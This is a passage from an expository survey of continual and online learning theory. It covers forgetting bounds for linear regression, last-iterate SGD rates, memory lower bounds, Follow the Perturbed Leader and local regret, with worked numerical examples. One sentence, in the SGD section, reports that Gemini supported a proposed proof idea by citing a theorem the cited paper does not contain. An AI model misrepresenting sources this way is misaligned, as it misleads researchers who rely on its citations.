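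Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in networks that classified handwritten digits. Each task scrambled the pixels and labels differently, so learning one task helped little with another. Every second task was the same, and the others never came back. A network with a replay buffer of 1,000 examples forgot the tasks that never returned, while one with a buffer of a million remembered them, but their average online accuracy was similar. When tasks lasted 2,000 steps, a network that erased its weights and buffer at every change of task did clearly worse than one that kept both. With 20,000 steps per task, it did only slightly worse, because it could relearn the returning task in a small part of the time available.

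Lifelong error weights each task by the time it takes up. A task that returns for ten rounds in 10,000 makes up 0.1% of the average, even if failure in those rounds would be very harmful. Memory can also matter in itself, for example if a customer has paid for a system that still performs all its earlier tasks. Lanzillotta and colleagues accept that joint learning remains the right standard where memory matters more than current performance, and that goals such as fairness or worst-case performance may favour other methods.

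### High accuracy without looking at the input

A good online score doesn't always show that the learner has learned what its designers intended. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tested a "blind" classifier, which ignores the images and predicts the most common label among the last few examples, on two chronological streams of photographs, CGLM (landmarks) and CLOC (locations). On CGLM, which has 10,788 classes, repeating the last label was right 50% of the time, compared with 0.01% for random guessing. On CLOC, predicting the most common of the last ten labels was right 17% of the time, compared with 2%.

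This works because similar images arrive together, for example when someone uploads several photographs of the same building. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) also describes such bursts and reports that online accuracy falls steadily as the correct labels take longer to arrive.

Neural networks can exploit the bursts too. Hammoud and colleagues built OverAdapt, a method that trains only the last layer of a network and uses only the most recent examples. Its online accuracy was 82% on CGLM and 27% on CLOC, but the final model's accuracy on images from the whole stream was 5% and 1%.

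The blind classifier can have low regret because it predicts well, and the theory doesn't require a learner to use the image. Its regret could even be negative if the comparator is a fixed image classifier, which has no access to recent labels. A high online score therefore doesn't show that a network has learned to recognise landmarks. The results on CLEAR and MD5 avoid this problem because Lanzillotta and colleagues measured accuracy on separate test images.

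Hammoud and colleagues propose near-future accuracy, which tests the model on an example further ahead in the stream instead of the next one. They choose the smallest gap at which the blind classifier does no better than chance, which is 256 examples on CGLM and 16,384 on CLOC. By this measure, OverAdapt's accuracy on CGLM is about 70 percentage points lower, while networks that train on random samples of all past data score about the same as before and overtake it. On these streams, much of the apparent conflict between adapting and remembering came from how researchers measured adaptation. Some conflict remains on CLOC, where the appendix to *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* reports that training on a mixture of recent and older examples gave the best near-future accuracy but retained only about half as much as training on random samples of all past data.

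Hammoud and colleagues report adaptation and retention separately, as *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (2023) did earlier. A later survey, *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (2024), describes near-future accuracy as a new measure for online continual learning. *CaLLM* (2026), a method for updating language models, has one protocol that scores the model on each small chunk of data before training on it, and another that presents whole tasks in sequence. *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* (2025) points out that average accuracy and measures of transfer between tasks can't show whether a model relies on robust features or misleading cues. It proposes a diagnostic test, but the evaluator has to know or guess which cues to look for.

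Another weakness of forgetting measures is that they depend on where one task ends and the next begins. In *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026) trained models to forecast 40 weeks of network traffic, dividing the same stream into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days. Forecasting error and forgetting changed substantially with the task length, even though the model and training budget stayed the same. Small shifts in the boundaries had the largest effect on the pattern of change between tasks when the tasks were short. Lifelong error can be calculated without task boundaries, but it still depends on them if the learner uses them in training, for example to decide when to reset its weights.

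## Forgetting and memory when the learner does not choose the order of tasks

Where old tasks still matter, the order in which tasks arrive can decide how much a learner forgets, and the learner usually has no say in it. For linear regression, we can calculate the effect. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, study a model that predicts w · x from an input x and learns a sequence of regression tasks under three assumptions:

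- The model has more weights than any task has independent examples, so many weight vectors fit each task perfectly.
- At least one weight vector, w*, fits all the tasks.
- The learner runs gradient descent on each task until the error is zero, starting from the weights it had after the previous task. It never sees old data again.

The opposite-label stream violates the second assumption because no weight fits both of its tasks. When tasks share a solution, they don't conflict, so any forgetting comes from how the learner trains.

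### Fitting a task is a projection

With two weights and one example (x, y), the weights that fit the task form the line w · x = y. The gradient of the squared error is a multiple of x, which is perpendicular to this line, so gradient descent moves the weights straight towards the line and ends at the point nearest to where they started. With more weights and more examples, fitting a task still projects the weights onto the task's solution set.

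Since w* lies in every solution set, Pythagoras' theorem applies to each projection. The squared distance to w* falls by the square of the distance the weights move, so training on a new task never moves the weights further from w*.

Now suppose that the solution lines of two tasks cross at w* at an angle θ, and that the weights lie on the first line at distance 1 from w*. Fitting the second task moves them to a point on the second line at distance cos θ from w*. That point is cos θ sin θ away from the first line. If the first task's input has length 1, its squared error is now

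cos²θ sin²θ = sin²(2θ)/4.

Forgetting is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals 1/4, and it is zero at 0 and 90 degrees. Similar tasks interfere little because the weights hardly need to move, and very different tasks interfere little because fitting the second one takes the weights almost directly to w*. Evron and colleagues prove a version for any two tasks, using the principal angles between them, which extend the angle between two lines to higher dimensions. The learner forgets nothing, whatever the labels, if and only if every principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees.

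If the learner keeps alternating between the two tasks, each switch multiplies the distance to w* by cos θ. After k fits, the squared error on the task it did not just train on is cos^(2(k−1)) θ · sin²θ:

| Angle between the lines | After 2 fits | After 10 fits | After 100 fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6° | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| 18° | 0.086 | 0.039 | below 0.00001 |
| 45° | 0.250 | 0.001 | practically 0 |
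| 80° | 0.029 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

After 100 fits, the most similar pair, at 6 degrees, has the highest error. The weights are still 0.58 away from w*, but even this error is small because the two lines are so close together. Convergence to w* can be arbitrarily slow only when the tasks are nearly identical. This is why forgetting has bounds that hold for every pair of tasks, but the distance to w* does not. After k fits, the error at the worst angle is about 1/(ek), or 0.0037 for k = 100.

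### Worst-case, cyclic and random orders

For longer sequences, forgetting after k tasks is the average squared error of the final weights on those tasks. Each task's error was zero just after training on it, so this is also the average rise in error. If the starting weights are at most 1 away from w* and no task's squared error exceeds the squared distance from the weights to its solution set, forgetting lies between 0 and 1.

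In the worst order, the learner forgets almost everything. Evron and colleagues prove that some sequences of k tasks bring forgetting to within a constant times 1/√k of the maximum. Their idea also works in two dimensions. Suppose the first 9,900 of 10,000 tasks share a solution line, and the starting weights lie on it at distance 1 from w*. Each of the last 100 tasks turns the line by another 0.9 degrees, so the final line is perpendicular to the first. Each turn brings the weights only slightly closer to w*, and they end at a squared distance of 0.976 from it. Because they now lie on a line perpendicular to that of the first 9,900 tasks, the squared error on each of those tasks is also 0.976, and forgetting is about 0.97.

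The same learner has almost no regret. Its loss on each new task, before training on it, is the square of the distance it then moves. By Pythagoras' theorem, these losses add up to the total fall in squared distance to w*, which is 1 − 0.976 = 0.024 over all 10,000 tasks. The comparator w* has zero loss, so this is also the static regret. In this model, total regret is at most 1 for any order of tasks, even one chosen by an adaptive opponent. Low regret therefore does not prevent forgetting, even when one weight vector would solve every task.

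Repeating the tasks reduces forgetting. If T tasks recur in a fixed cycle, Evron and colleagues show that forgetting after k fits is at most T²/√k once k exceeds T². It is also at most T²(d − r)/(2k), where d is the number of weights and r is the largest number of independent examples in any task. For some sets of tasks, it is at least T²/(24ek). A later upper bound of T³/k does not depend on d. With ten tasks and 10,000 fits, T²/√k is 1, which is too large to be informative, while T³/k is 0.1, ignoring constants.

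For tasks drawn uniformly at random, with repeats allowed, the paper's bound on expected forgetting is 9(d − r̄)/k, where d is the number of weights, r̄ is the average number of independent examples per task, and k is the number of tasks fitted so far. The bound doesn't grow with the number of different tasks, but for a model with a million weights and small tasks, it is uninformative until the learner has fitted about nine million tasks. It remained an open question whether forgetting depends on the dimension d.

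### Random order as stochastic gradient descent

Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, removed the dimension by treating each task as a single step of stochastic gradient descent. For each task m, let

f_m(w) = ½ × (distance from w to the solution set of task m)².

The gradient of f_m at w is w minus the nearest solution, so a gradient step of size 1 lands on that solution, which is where full training on the task would end. Fitting one task after another is therefore online gradient descent on the functions f_m. When the tasks arrive in random order, it is stochastic gradient descent on the average of these functions.

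Online-to-batch conversion then turns the total regret bound of 1 into a guarantee that the average of the first k weight vectors has an expected squared error of at most 1/k on a random task. But a continual learner normally uses its latest weights, which can have a large error even when the average has a small one. Bounding the error of the latest weights is harder, particularly with a step size as large as 1, which most earlier theorems excluded.

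The known rate for the last point improved quickly. Evron and colleagues proved that forgetting after k tasks is at most of order 1/k^(1/4) in any dimension. Attia and others improved this to 1/√k in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025). Dereziński and Dong reached 1/k^(3/4) in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (2026), and two months later they proved 1/k in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026). For 10,000 tasks, ignoring constants, these rates are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001.

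Two AI models found the last of these proofs. Gemini proposed a link to functional analysis but supported it with a theorem that the cited paper doesn't contain. When the researchers gave the idea to ChatGPT, it produced an elementary proof.

*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, October 2026) gives a simpler proof that also covers larger steps. The loss on each task is half the squared distance from the weights to that task's solution set. If the starting weights are at distance 1 from w*, expected forgetting after k random tasks is at most 10/k, which is 0.001 for 10,000 tasks.

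Both proofs of the 1/k rate use the following argument:

1. When the learner fits a task, its squared distance to w* falls by the squared distance from its weights to the task's solution set. So the expected error on a new random task equals the expected fall.
2. All the falls together add up to at most 1, so the average over k tasks is at most 1/k. The proof has to show that the last fall isn't much larger than the average.
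3. Take a run of k + 1 random tasks and delete any one of them. The tasks are independent draws, so what remains has the same distribution as a run of k tasks. The expected last fall is therefore the average effect of deleting one task.
4. The effects of all k + 1 deletions add up to at most a constant, which is 3 in Dereziński and Dong's proof. The expected last fall is at most 3/(k + 1).

This bounds the error on a new task, but forgetting concerns tasks that have already influenced the weights. Another lemma shows that expected forgetting is at most twice the expected loss on a new task, plus 1/k.

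Schliserman and Koren also cover classification tasks that a single linear rule can separate. With very weak regularisation, fitting such a task amounts to projecting onto a convex set with flat sides. Their forgetting bound for k tasks is 129 log²(ek)/k, which is uninformative for 10,000 tasks but about 0.03 for a million.

Evron and colleagues prove that forgetting also tends to zero when each task appears only once, provided the order is random and the sequence is long. In the example with 10,000 lines, shuffling the tasks almost always puts the perpendicular task directly after one of the 9,900 with the original line. The learner then projects from the original line onto its perpendicular, lands exactly on w*, and forgets nothing afterward.

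These results apply to many standard benchmarks, which create tasks by permuting pixels or splitting classes at random. Evron and colleagues warn that forgetting may fade on such benchmarks without any special method, which makes it harder to tell whether a method works. They also point out that real tasks often change gradually. The slow turn in the worst-case example is one such change, and the random-order bounds don't cover it.

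### What regularisation adds

Many continual learning methods penalise changes to the weights. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (Levinstein, Attia and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖w − w_{t−1}‖² when fitting task t, so the learner moves only part of the way to the solution set. With a suitable fixed λ, the expected loss over all tasks after training on k random ones is at most 5 ln k/k, or about 0.005 for 10,000 tasks. A penalty that grows over time improves the rate to 1/k. Limiting the number of gradient steps per task has the same effect as the penalty.

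No learner can do better than order 1/k in the worst case, because some tasks may not have appeared yet. For example, suppose each of k tasks reveals one coordinate of w*, and each coordinate is either 1/√k or −1/√k. After k random draws, the learner has missed about 37% of the tasks, and it can't guess the signs of their coordinates. Each missed task has an expected squared error of at least 1/k, so the average over all tasks is at least about 0.37/k.

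When Levinstein and colleagues published their result, the best bound for unregularised training was much weaker, so regularisation seemed to make a large difference. The 2026 proofs show that unregularised training achieves the same 1/k rate, so for random orders with a shared solution, regularisation can improve the worst case by at most a constant factor. Regularisation can help more when the order is cyclic. Levinstein and colleagues list a bound by Cai and Diakonikolas for regularised training that grows in proportion to T, up to a logarithmic factor, while unregularised training has a lower bound that grows like T².

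### One pass over each task

The projection results assume that the learner trains on each task until its error is zero. In online continual learning, the learner sees each example only once and may move on before it has fitted the task. *Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, 2026) analyses this case for convex losses, without assuming that the tasks share a solution. The learner makes one pass over n examples of each task in random order, with step size γ. Forgetting is the increase in squared distance between the weights and an earlier task's best parameters, from the end of training on that task to the end of the sequence, averaged over the earlier tasks.

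For strongly convex losses with curvature at least μ, their bound depends on the factor

q = 4(1 − γμ)^n.

In the bound, each later task multiplies the effect of earlier changes by q. Longer tasks make q smaller, and it drops below 1 at about 1,400 examples per task if γμ = 0.001. As tasks get longer still, the part of the bound due to differences between tasks shrinks towards twice the average squared distance between the last task's best parameters and those of earlier tasks. But the part due to gradient noise grows in proportion to task length, so the bound eventually rises. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, task length appears only in the noise term, and the proof requires smaller steps for longer tasks.

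The best order of tasks also depends on q. If q is below 1, the bound is lower when similar tasks are far apart, because differences that involve the last task count most. If q is above 1, or the losses aren't strongly convex, the part of the bound due to task differences is lower when similar tasks are next to each other.

Cao and colleagues tested these trends on small fully connected networks, which have non-convex losses. They used six tasks from Split-CIFAR-100, with ten image classes per task, and six from permuted MNIST, where each task scrambles the pixels of handwritten digits in a different way. The networks used no replay, and the results are averages over five random seeds. "Change" is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks, in percentage points:

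| Examples per task | Permuted MNIST: final accuracy | Permuted MNIST: change | Split-CIFAR-100: final accuracy | Split-CIFAR-100: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 72.5% | +3.0 | 44.4% | −18.0 |
| 2,500 | 68.7% | −7.3 | 42.5% | −24.8 |
| 5,000 | 57.9% | −15.6 | 39.5% | −25.3 |

Longer tasks caused more forgetting and lower final accuracy, as the noise terms in the bounds suggest. But more examples also meant more updates, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. With batches of 128, the networks received only about 12 to 40 updates per task, so the results describe networks early in training.

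Forgetting also increased as tasks became less similar. On permuted MNIST, accuracy on earlier tasks rose by 0.6 points when the target task used the first task's pixel order, but fell by 5.5 points when it used a completely different one. The bounds can only increase as the best parameters move apart, so they can't reproduce the decline in forgetting beyond 45 degrees in the two-line example.

Moving two similar tasks from adjacent positions to opposite ends of the sequence reduced final accuracy by about two points on both benchmarks. This is weak evidence for the theory. It fits the case where the bounds favour keeping similar tasks together, but the opposite result would have fitted the other case, and the value of q for a neural network is unclear.

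*Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats the number of updates N and the number of examples n separately. It splits forgetting on unseen data into the rise in error on the old training examples and the gaps between training and test error. For convex losses and a constant step size, the bound on these gaps grows like N/n, so extra updates on the same examples loosen it. If the step size keeps shrinking across tasks instead of restarting with each one, the bound for every task after the first no longer depends on N. But later tasks then change the weights less and less, which makes those tasks harder to learn.

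The bound on the rise in training error doesn't require convexity. It is lower when the gradients of old and new tasks point in similar directions along the training path. Since nobody knows that path in advance, the bound is more useful for explaining forgetting than for predicting it.

### How much a learner must store

A learner with more memory could avoid forgetting by storing old examples. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng study how much memory this takes in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (2022). In their setting the final model must work on every task, whereas earlier memory bounds for choosing among experts concerned losses incurred during learning.

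Each task is a distribution over labelled examples, and some rule in a known class of VC dimension d fits all the tasks. Storing one input takes b bits. The learner visits the tasks in sequence and can draw any number of examples from the current one, but it carries only the contents of its memory to the next. An (ε, δ)-continual learner ends with a function that, with probability at least 1 − δ, has an error rate of at most ε on every task. This function need not belong to the class.

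Chen and colleagues prove that for every k and d, every ε up to 0.01 and every sufficiently large b, there is a class of VC dimension 2d for which any (ε, 0.01)-continual learner needs at least a constant times kdb/ε bits of memory for k + 1 tasks. Storing about d/ε examples from each task and finding a rule at the end that fits them all takes the same amount of memory, up to logarithmic factors. So in the worst case, no method can use much less memory than a replay buffer that grows with the number of tasks.

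The proof turns learning into a communication problem with three people. Alice holds the first k tasks, Bob holds the last one, and Charlie must label a test example. Alice runs the learner on her tasks and sends its memory to Bob. Bob continues the run on his task and sends the final memory to Charlie. If the learner works, Charlie can label the example correctly, so any lower bound on the length of these messages is also a lower bound on the learner's memory.

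A simplified version, with ε held constant, shows why the messages must be long. Each of Alice's k tasks contains d secret numbers between 1 and B, where B = kd, and all her examples are labeled 1. Bob's task refers to one of Alice's tasks, chosen at random. For each of its d positions, Bob has half of the possible numbers, all labeled 0 and never including the secret one. Charlie receives a number for one position in that task and must decide whether it is Alice's secret number or one of Bob's.

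Alice doesn't know which of her kd secrets will matter. If her message is much shorter than kd bits, it contains almost no information about the one that does. Bob must then describe his own set of numbers to Charlie, which also takes on the order of kd bits. The argument needs Charlie because without him, Bob could use a function that looks up every example in his own data, and the memory it takes would not count. In the full proof, lines over a finite field replace the secret numbers. Each secret then requires about b bits, which raises the bound to kdb for constant ε.

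The tasks in this proof are random and don't react to the learner, so the bound holds even against an oblivious opponent. But the bound doesn't apply to every class of rules. In linear regression with d weights, a learner can keep running sums of XᵀX and Xᵀy over all tasks, where X contains a task's inputs and y its labels. From these d² + d numbers, it can find weights that fit every task, whatever the order or number of tasks. For a network with a million weights, a d × d matrix would have a trillion entries.

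Extra passes over the sequence greatly reduce the memory needed. Chen and colleagues give a learner that makes c passes and uses about (k/ε)^(2/c) · db bits, up to logarithmic factors. For 100 tasks and an error rate of 0.01, the single-pass bound is of order 10,000 · db bits, while a learner that makes eight passes needs about 10 · db. The algorithm uses multiplicative weights, like Hedge, to focus each pass on examples that its earlier rules got wrong, and it combines these rules into the final function.

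That combined function usually lies outside the original class. If the learner must end with a single rule from the class, extra passes help much less, because some classes then require roughly kdb/(c³ε) bits of memory. A robot that keeps returning to the same places can make extra passes, but a learner that sees each task only once cannot.

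## Regret when losses are not convex

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, and without convexity even low static regret is hard to guarantee. A learner can still achieve it by randomising, if it has a subroutine that finds global minima. Without such a subroutine, theorems guarantee only that the learner will reach points where the loss is nearly flat.

### Deterministic learners fail

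On convex losses, online gradient descent has low regret without making any random choices. Suggala and Netrapalli prove that no deterministic learner can match this on general non-convex losses, however much computing power it has. Suppose the learner chooses a number between −1 and 1. An opponent that knows the algorithm can work out every choice x_t in advance, and it places a spike of loss there:

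f_t(x) = max(0, 1/2 − |x − x_t|).

The learner loses 1/2 in every round. But each spike's average height over the whole interval is at most 1/8, so some fixed point has an average loss of at most 1/8 over all rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the learner has lost 5,000 and the best fixed point has lost at most 1,250, so the regret is at least 3,750.

A convex loss can't penalise only the learner's position in this way. If it is lower at some point u than at x_t, it keeps rising beyond x_t in the direction away from u, so the learner can use the gradient to tell which way to move. Convexity also makes randomising unnecessary, because the loss of the learner's average choice is no higher than the expected loss of a random one. With a non-convex loss, the average of two good choices can be bad, as with the network weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which average to (0, 0).

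Penalising large weights, a common way to stabilise follow-the-leader on convex losses, doesn't help either. *Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle* (Agarwal, Gonen and Hazan, 2018) gives the example of a single neuron that outputs wx if this is positive and 0 otherwise. All negative values of wx produce the same output, so weights near zero are not a safe compromise.

### Follow the Perturbed Leader

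Follow the Perturbed Leader stabilises follow-the-leader with random noise instead. For a learner with d parameters, each round t has three steps:

1. Draw a random vector σ_t, whose d coordinates are independent and follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/η.
2. Ask an optimisation oracle for a vector w_t in W that minimises f_1(w) + … + f_{t−1}(w) − σ_t · w.
3. Play w_t and observe f_t.

The noise tilts the graph of the past losses in a random direction. The proof assumes an oblivious opponent, so it can use a single draw σ for all rounds. Drawing new noise each round extends the guarantee to adaptive opponents.

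The proof compares the learner with an imaginary one that sees one round ahead and plays w_{t+1} in round t. In one dimension, where W is an interval of length D, the imaginary learner's expected regret is at most D/η, a bound that comes from the noise. If no loss changes by more than L per unit of distance, the real learner loses at most L|w_t − w_{t+1}| more than the imaginary one in each round. The rest of the proof shows that w_t and w_{t+1} are close on average.

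w_t and w_{t+1} minimise objectives with the same noise σ, but the objective for w_{t+1} also includes f_t. Increasing σ by slightly more than L adds a term that falls by more than L per unit of distance to the right, while f_t rises by at most L per unit. So the minimiser under the larger noise, with or without f_t, lies at least as far right as both minimisers under the smaller noise. If we plot w_t and w_{t+1} against σ, both curves rise and stay within a band of height D, and moving either curve left by slightly more than L makes it at least as high as the other. The area between them is therefore at most LD. The density of the exponential noise is never above η, so the expected gap between w_t and w_{t+1} is at most ηLD.

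The learner can still jump from one valley to a distant one, but only for a small range of noise values. With D = L = 1 and η = 0.01, the chance that it jumps across the whole interval in a given round is at most 1%. Adding both parts gives

Regret_T ≤ ηL²DT + D/η,

which is 2DL√T for η = 1/(L√T). Over 10,000 rounds with D = L = 1, this is 200, twice the bound for gradient descent on convex losses.

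With more parameters, the proof changes the noise one coordinate at a time, but a new loss can depend on all the coordinates at once. Agarwal and colleagues needed much larger changes to outweigh the new loss, and their average regret fell only as T^(−1/3). Suggala and Netrapalli treat separately the coordinates that each account for at least a fraction 1/(10d) of the total movement. For these, a change of 100Ld is enough, and the other coordinates together make up less than a tenth of the movement. This improves the rate to T^(−1/2), matching the best rate for convex losses. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and the dimension, average regret is 0.001 at the new rate, compared with 0.01 at the old one.

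However, the regret bound grows quickly with the number of parameters, d, which is large for neural networks. With a perfect oracle, Suggala and Netrapalli's constants give a bound of about 22 d^(3/2) DL√T, where D is the range of each parameter and L limits how much the loss changes per unit of total movement across the parameters. Two weight vectors can differ in loss by at most dDL in each round, so regret can never exceed dDLT. The bound improves on this only once T exceeds about 500d, which is 500 million rounds for a network with a million weights.

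The algorithm can also use predictions, as Rakhlin and Sridharan's method does for convex losses. Suggala and Netrapalli add a guess of the next loss to the past losses before calling the oracle. L in the bound then measures how fast the error of the guess changes. If the new L is a tenth of the original, then with a suitable η the regret bound is also a tenth of the original.

### What the oracle has to do

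The oracle may miss the minimum by at most α + β‖σ‖₁, where ‖σ‖₁ is the sum of the noise coordinates. To keep the T^(−1/2) rate, α must be of order 1/√T and β of order 1/T. In the one-dimensional example with 10,000 rounds, α is 0.01 and β is 0.0001. The noise averages 100, so the permitted error is about 0.02. That error applies to the sum of up to 10,000 losses, so it is about two millionths per loss.

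Suggala and Netrapalli consider the assumption reasonable because stochastic gradient descent seems to find approximate global minima quickly, even for deep networks. The evidence is that networks often reach a training loss near zero, which must be close to the minimum because the loss can't be negative. But the oracle has to minimise the training loss minus a random linear term, and the minimum of that combination is unknown, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the learner has found it.

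The oracle also needs the sum of all past losses, and each of a network's losses depends on that round's data. In linear regression, running sums can replace the old data, but networks in general have no equivalent. The learner therefore has to store every example from every task and retrain on all of them in each round. Even one pass over the stored data per round means processing about 50 million losses over 10,000 rounds. This is joint training with an unlimited replay buffer, whereas much continual learning research assumes that the learner can't keep or revisit most of its old data.

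An estimate from a limited buffer would not be accurate enough for the proof. Suppose the learner estimates the sum of 10,000 past losses from a random 1,000 of them, and a given network's losses have a standard deviation of 0.1 across examples. The estimate is then typically off by about 30, or 1,500 times the permitted error. Such a learner might still do well, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

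### How much computation an oracle saves

Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, study a learner that chooses among N experts and has an oracle that instantly finds the best expert for any set of past losses. They ask how much computation the learner needs to bring its average regret below a fixed level. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the answers are:

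| Setting | Computation | For a trillion experts |
|---|---|---|
| Any losses, no oracle | N | 1 trillion |
| Any losses, with an oracle | √N | 1 million |
| I.i.d. losses, with an oracle | log N | about 28 |

So an oracle helps far less with worst-case losses than with i.i.d. ones. To prove that √N is necessary, Hazan and Koren hide good experts among the others. For example, a million experts are split into 1,000 groups, each with one randomly placed good expert. In round t, the good experts of groups t to 1,000 lose nothing, and every other expert loses 1. After the round, the learner finds out which expert in group t was the good one.

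The good expert of the last group never loses, but the oracle need not return it. All the good experts from group t onwards have had zero loss so far, so the oracle may return the one from group t, which the learner has already identified and which will lose in every later round. The learner therefore has to search the later groups itself. To get its average regret below 1/2, it must test at least 250 experts on average.

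Hazan and Koren apply the same idea to non-convex losses with d parameters by placing one expert at each corner of a d-dimensional cube. The computation then grows at least as fast as 2^(d/2), up to polynomial factors, and 2^(d/2) is about 10^15 for 100 parameters. Agarwal and colleagues prove that Follow the Perturbed Leader needs only a polynomial number of oracle calls, which is consistent with Hazan and Koren's result because their own oracle also accepts a random linear term. In the example with hidden experts, this term breaks the tie between the good experts, so the oracle can return one that the learner hasn't seen.

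Agarwal and colleagues argue that adding a linear term shouldn't make a non-convex problem harder to minimise. This is plausible for gradient descent, since the term only adds a constant vector to the gradient. But the learner relies heavily on the linear term, and oracles that don't allow one can be very weak. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (2025) considers a learner whose only access to a class of yes-or-no rules is an oracle that returns a rule with the fewest errors on given examples. Even if some rule in the class fits all the data, this learner's expected number of mistakes can grow like 2^L, where L is the Littlestone dimension of the class, while Littlestone's own learner makes at most L mistakes. For L = 20, 2^L is about a million.

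### Restarting when the losses change

The regret bound for Follow the Perturbed Leader compares it only with the best fixed choice, which is a weak benchmark when tasks conflict. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Online Non-convex Learning in Dynamic Environments*, restart the algorithm at regular intervals, as Besbes and colleagues did with gradient descent. They use the same batch length, (T/V_T)^(2/3), where V_T is the variation budget. The resulting dynamic regret against each round's minimiser is of order T^(2/3)(V_T + 1)^(1/3), the same as for convex losses.

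Restarting also reduces the memory the learner needs, because the oracle receives only the losses since the last restart. For T = 10,000 and V_T = 10, each batch has 100 rounds, so the learner never stores more than 99 past losses. But the guarantee is weak at this scale, since the regret bound is 4,000, or 0.4 per round, even in one dimension with D = L = 1. The oracle must still find a near-global minimum in every round.

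If V_T is unknown, Xu and Zhang run several copies with batch lengths of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and use Hedge to choose among them. The learner picks one copy at random in each round, since averaging the copies' weights could produce a bad network. The regret has the same order, but the method loses most of the memory saving. For 10,000 rounds there are 13 copies, and the longest batch has 8,192 rounds. Another version starts and stops copies on a fixed schedule of intervals. Its regret on every interval I is of order √(|I| log T), which matches the best known result for convex losses.

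*Online non-convex optimization with imperfect feedback* (2020) gives a method that reaches the same dynamic rate without restarts, so the learner keeps what it learned earlier. But according to Xu and Zhang, the method requires knowing V_T and relies on a random sampling oracle that is computationally intractable.

### Asking only for small gradients

Finding the global minimum of a general non-convex function is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm that always succeeds. Hazan, Singh and Zhang (2017), in *Efficient Regret Minimization in Non-Convex Games*, therefore replace regret with a goal that gradient descent can reach. Let F_t be the average of the last k losses. The local regret of the learner is

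Σ ‖∇F_t(w_t)‖²,

summed over all rounds. If w_t lies on the boundary of W, any part of the gradient step that would leave W doesn't count. When the loss never changes, low local regret means that the learner is close to a stationary point in most rounds.

Without the averaging, some sequences of losses defeat every learner. For example, if a coin toss decides in each round whether the loss is w or −w, the slope has size 1 everywhere inside the interval. *Regret minimization in stochastic non-convex learning via a proximal-gradient approach* (2020) notes that losses that are steep only near the learner's current point have the same effect. Even with averaging, an opponent can follow each coin toss with the opposite loss, so only the latest toss remains in the average, with a slope of size 1/k. Local regret of order T/k² is therefore unavoidable.

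Hazan and colleagues achieve this rate with a simple method. After each round, the learner runs gradient descent on F_t until the gradient is no longer than δ/k, and plays the resulting point next. The new loss then replaces the oldest of the k losses in the average. If no loss has a gradient longer than L, this changes the gradient of the average by at most 2L/k, so

local regret ≤ (δ + 2L)² T/k².

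For δ = L = 1, a window of k = 100 and T = 10,000 rounds, the bound on local regret is 9, and the gradient of the average loss over the window never has a norm above 0.03. The learner stores only the last 100 losses and needs no oracle. But the number of gradient steps grows in proportion to Tk, and every step uses the gradients of all k losses. For a fixed window, the bound is also proportional to T, so average local regret tends to zero only if the window keeps growing.

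A small gradient of the average is also weak evidence of a small gradient of the current loss unless the losses change slowly. *Dynamic Local Regret for Non-convex Online Forecasting* (2019) objects that averaging over the window evaluates the newest parameters on old losses, although a forecasting model should use the latest information. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* shows that local regret can stop growing while dynamic regret grows linearly, even for convex losses. If the losses alternate between w and −w on the interval from −1 to 1, their average over any window of even length is zero everywhere. A learner that stays at 0 has no local regret once the window is full, but the minimiser of each round's loss does better by 1, so the learner's dynamic regret over T rounds is T.

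This criticism depends on the goal. A learner could learn to predict the alternation, so the window criterion is too lenient here. If the signs came from coin tosses instead, staying at 0 would be as good as any other choice. Windowed measures are still used, for example in *Achieving Better Local Regret Bound for Online Non-Convex Bilevel Optimization* (2026), which studies problems with one optimisation nested inside another.

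### Using only the current loss

The stationarity framework removes the window and adds up the lengths of the current losses' gradients, without squaring them. For convex losses, this sum limits dynamic regret. The inequality from the gradient descent proof implies that f_t(w_t) − f_t(u) is at most D times the length of the gradient, for every u in W, and a similar bound holds on the boundary. Low dynamic regret also implies small gradients on average, even when the losses aren't convex. If the gradient changes smoothly and is large at w_t, one gradient step would lower the loss noticeably, so the loss at w_t can't be close to its minimum.

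The coin that chooses between w and −w defeats this measure too, so the framework limits the total change in the gradients from round to round. It gives bounds for two methods:

- If the learner takes many gradient steps on each loss, until the gradient is no longer than δ, the old gradient is small when the next loss arrives, and only the change in the gradient is new. Local regret is at most D/η + δT plus the total gradient variation.
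- If the learner takes one step per round, as in online gradient descent, each step lowers the current loss by an amount proportional to the squared gradient. The losses have a limited range, so these decreases can continue only if changes in the losses raise them again.

Suppose that D = 1, losses and gradients are at most 1 in size, and gradients change by no more than the distance moved. Over 10,000 rounds, with a step size of 1/2 and a total gradient variation of 10, the first method with δ = 0.01 has local regret of at most 112, or about 0.011 per round, but it may need up to 160,000 steps in a single round. With one step per round, the bound is about 1,060, or 0.11 per round.

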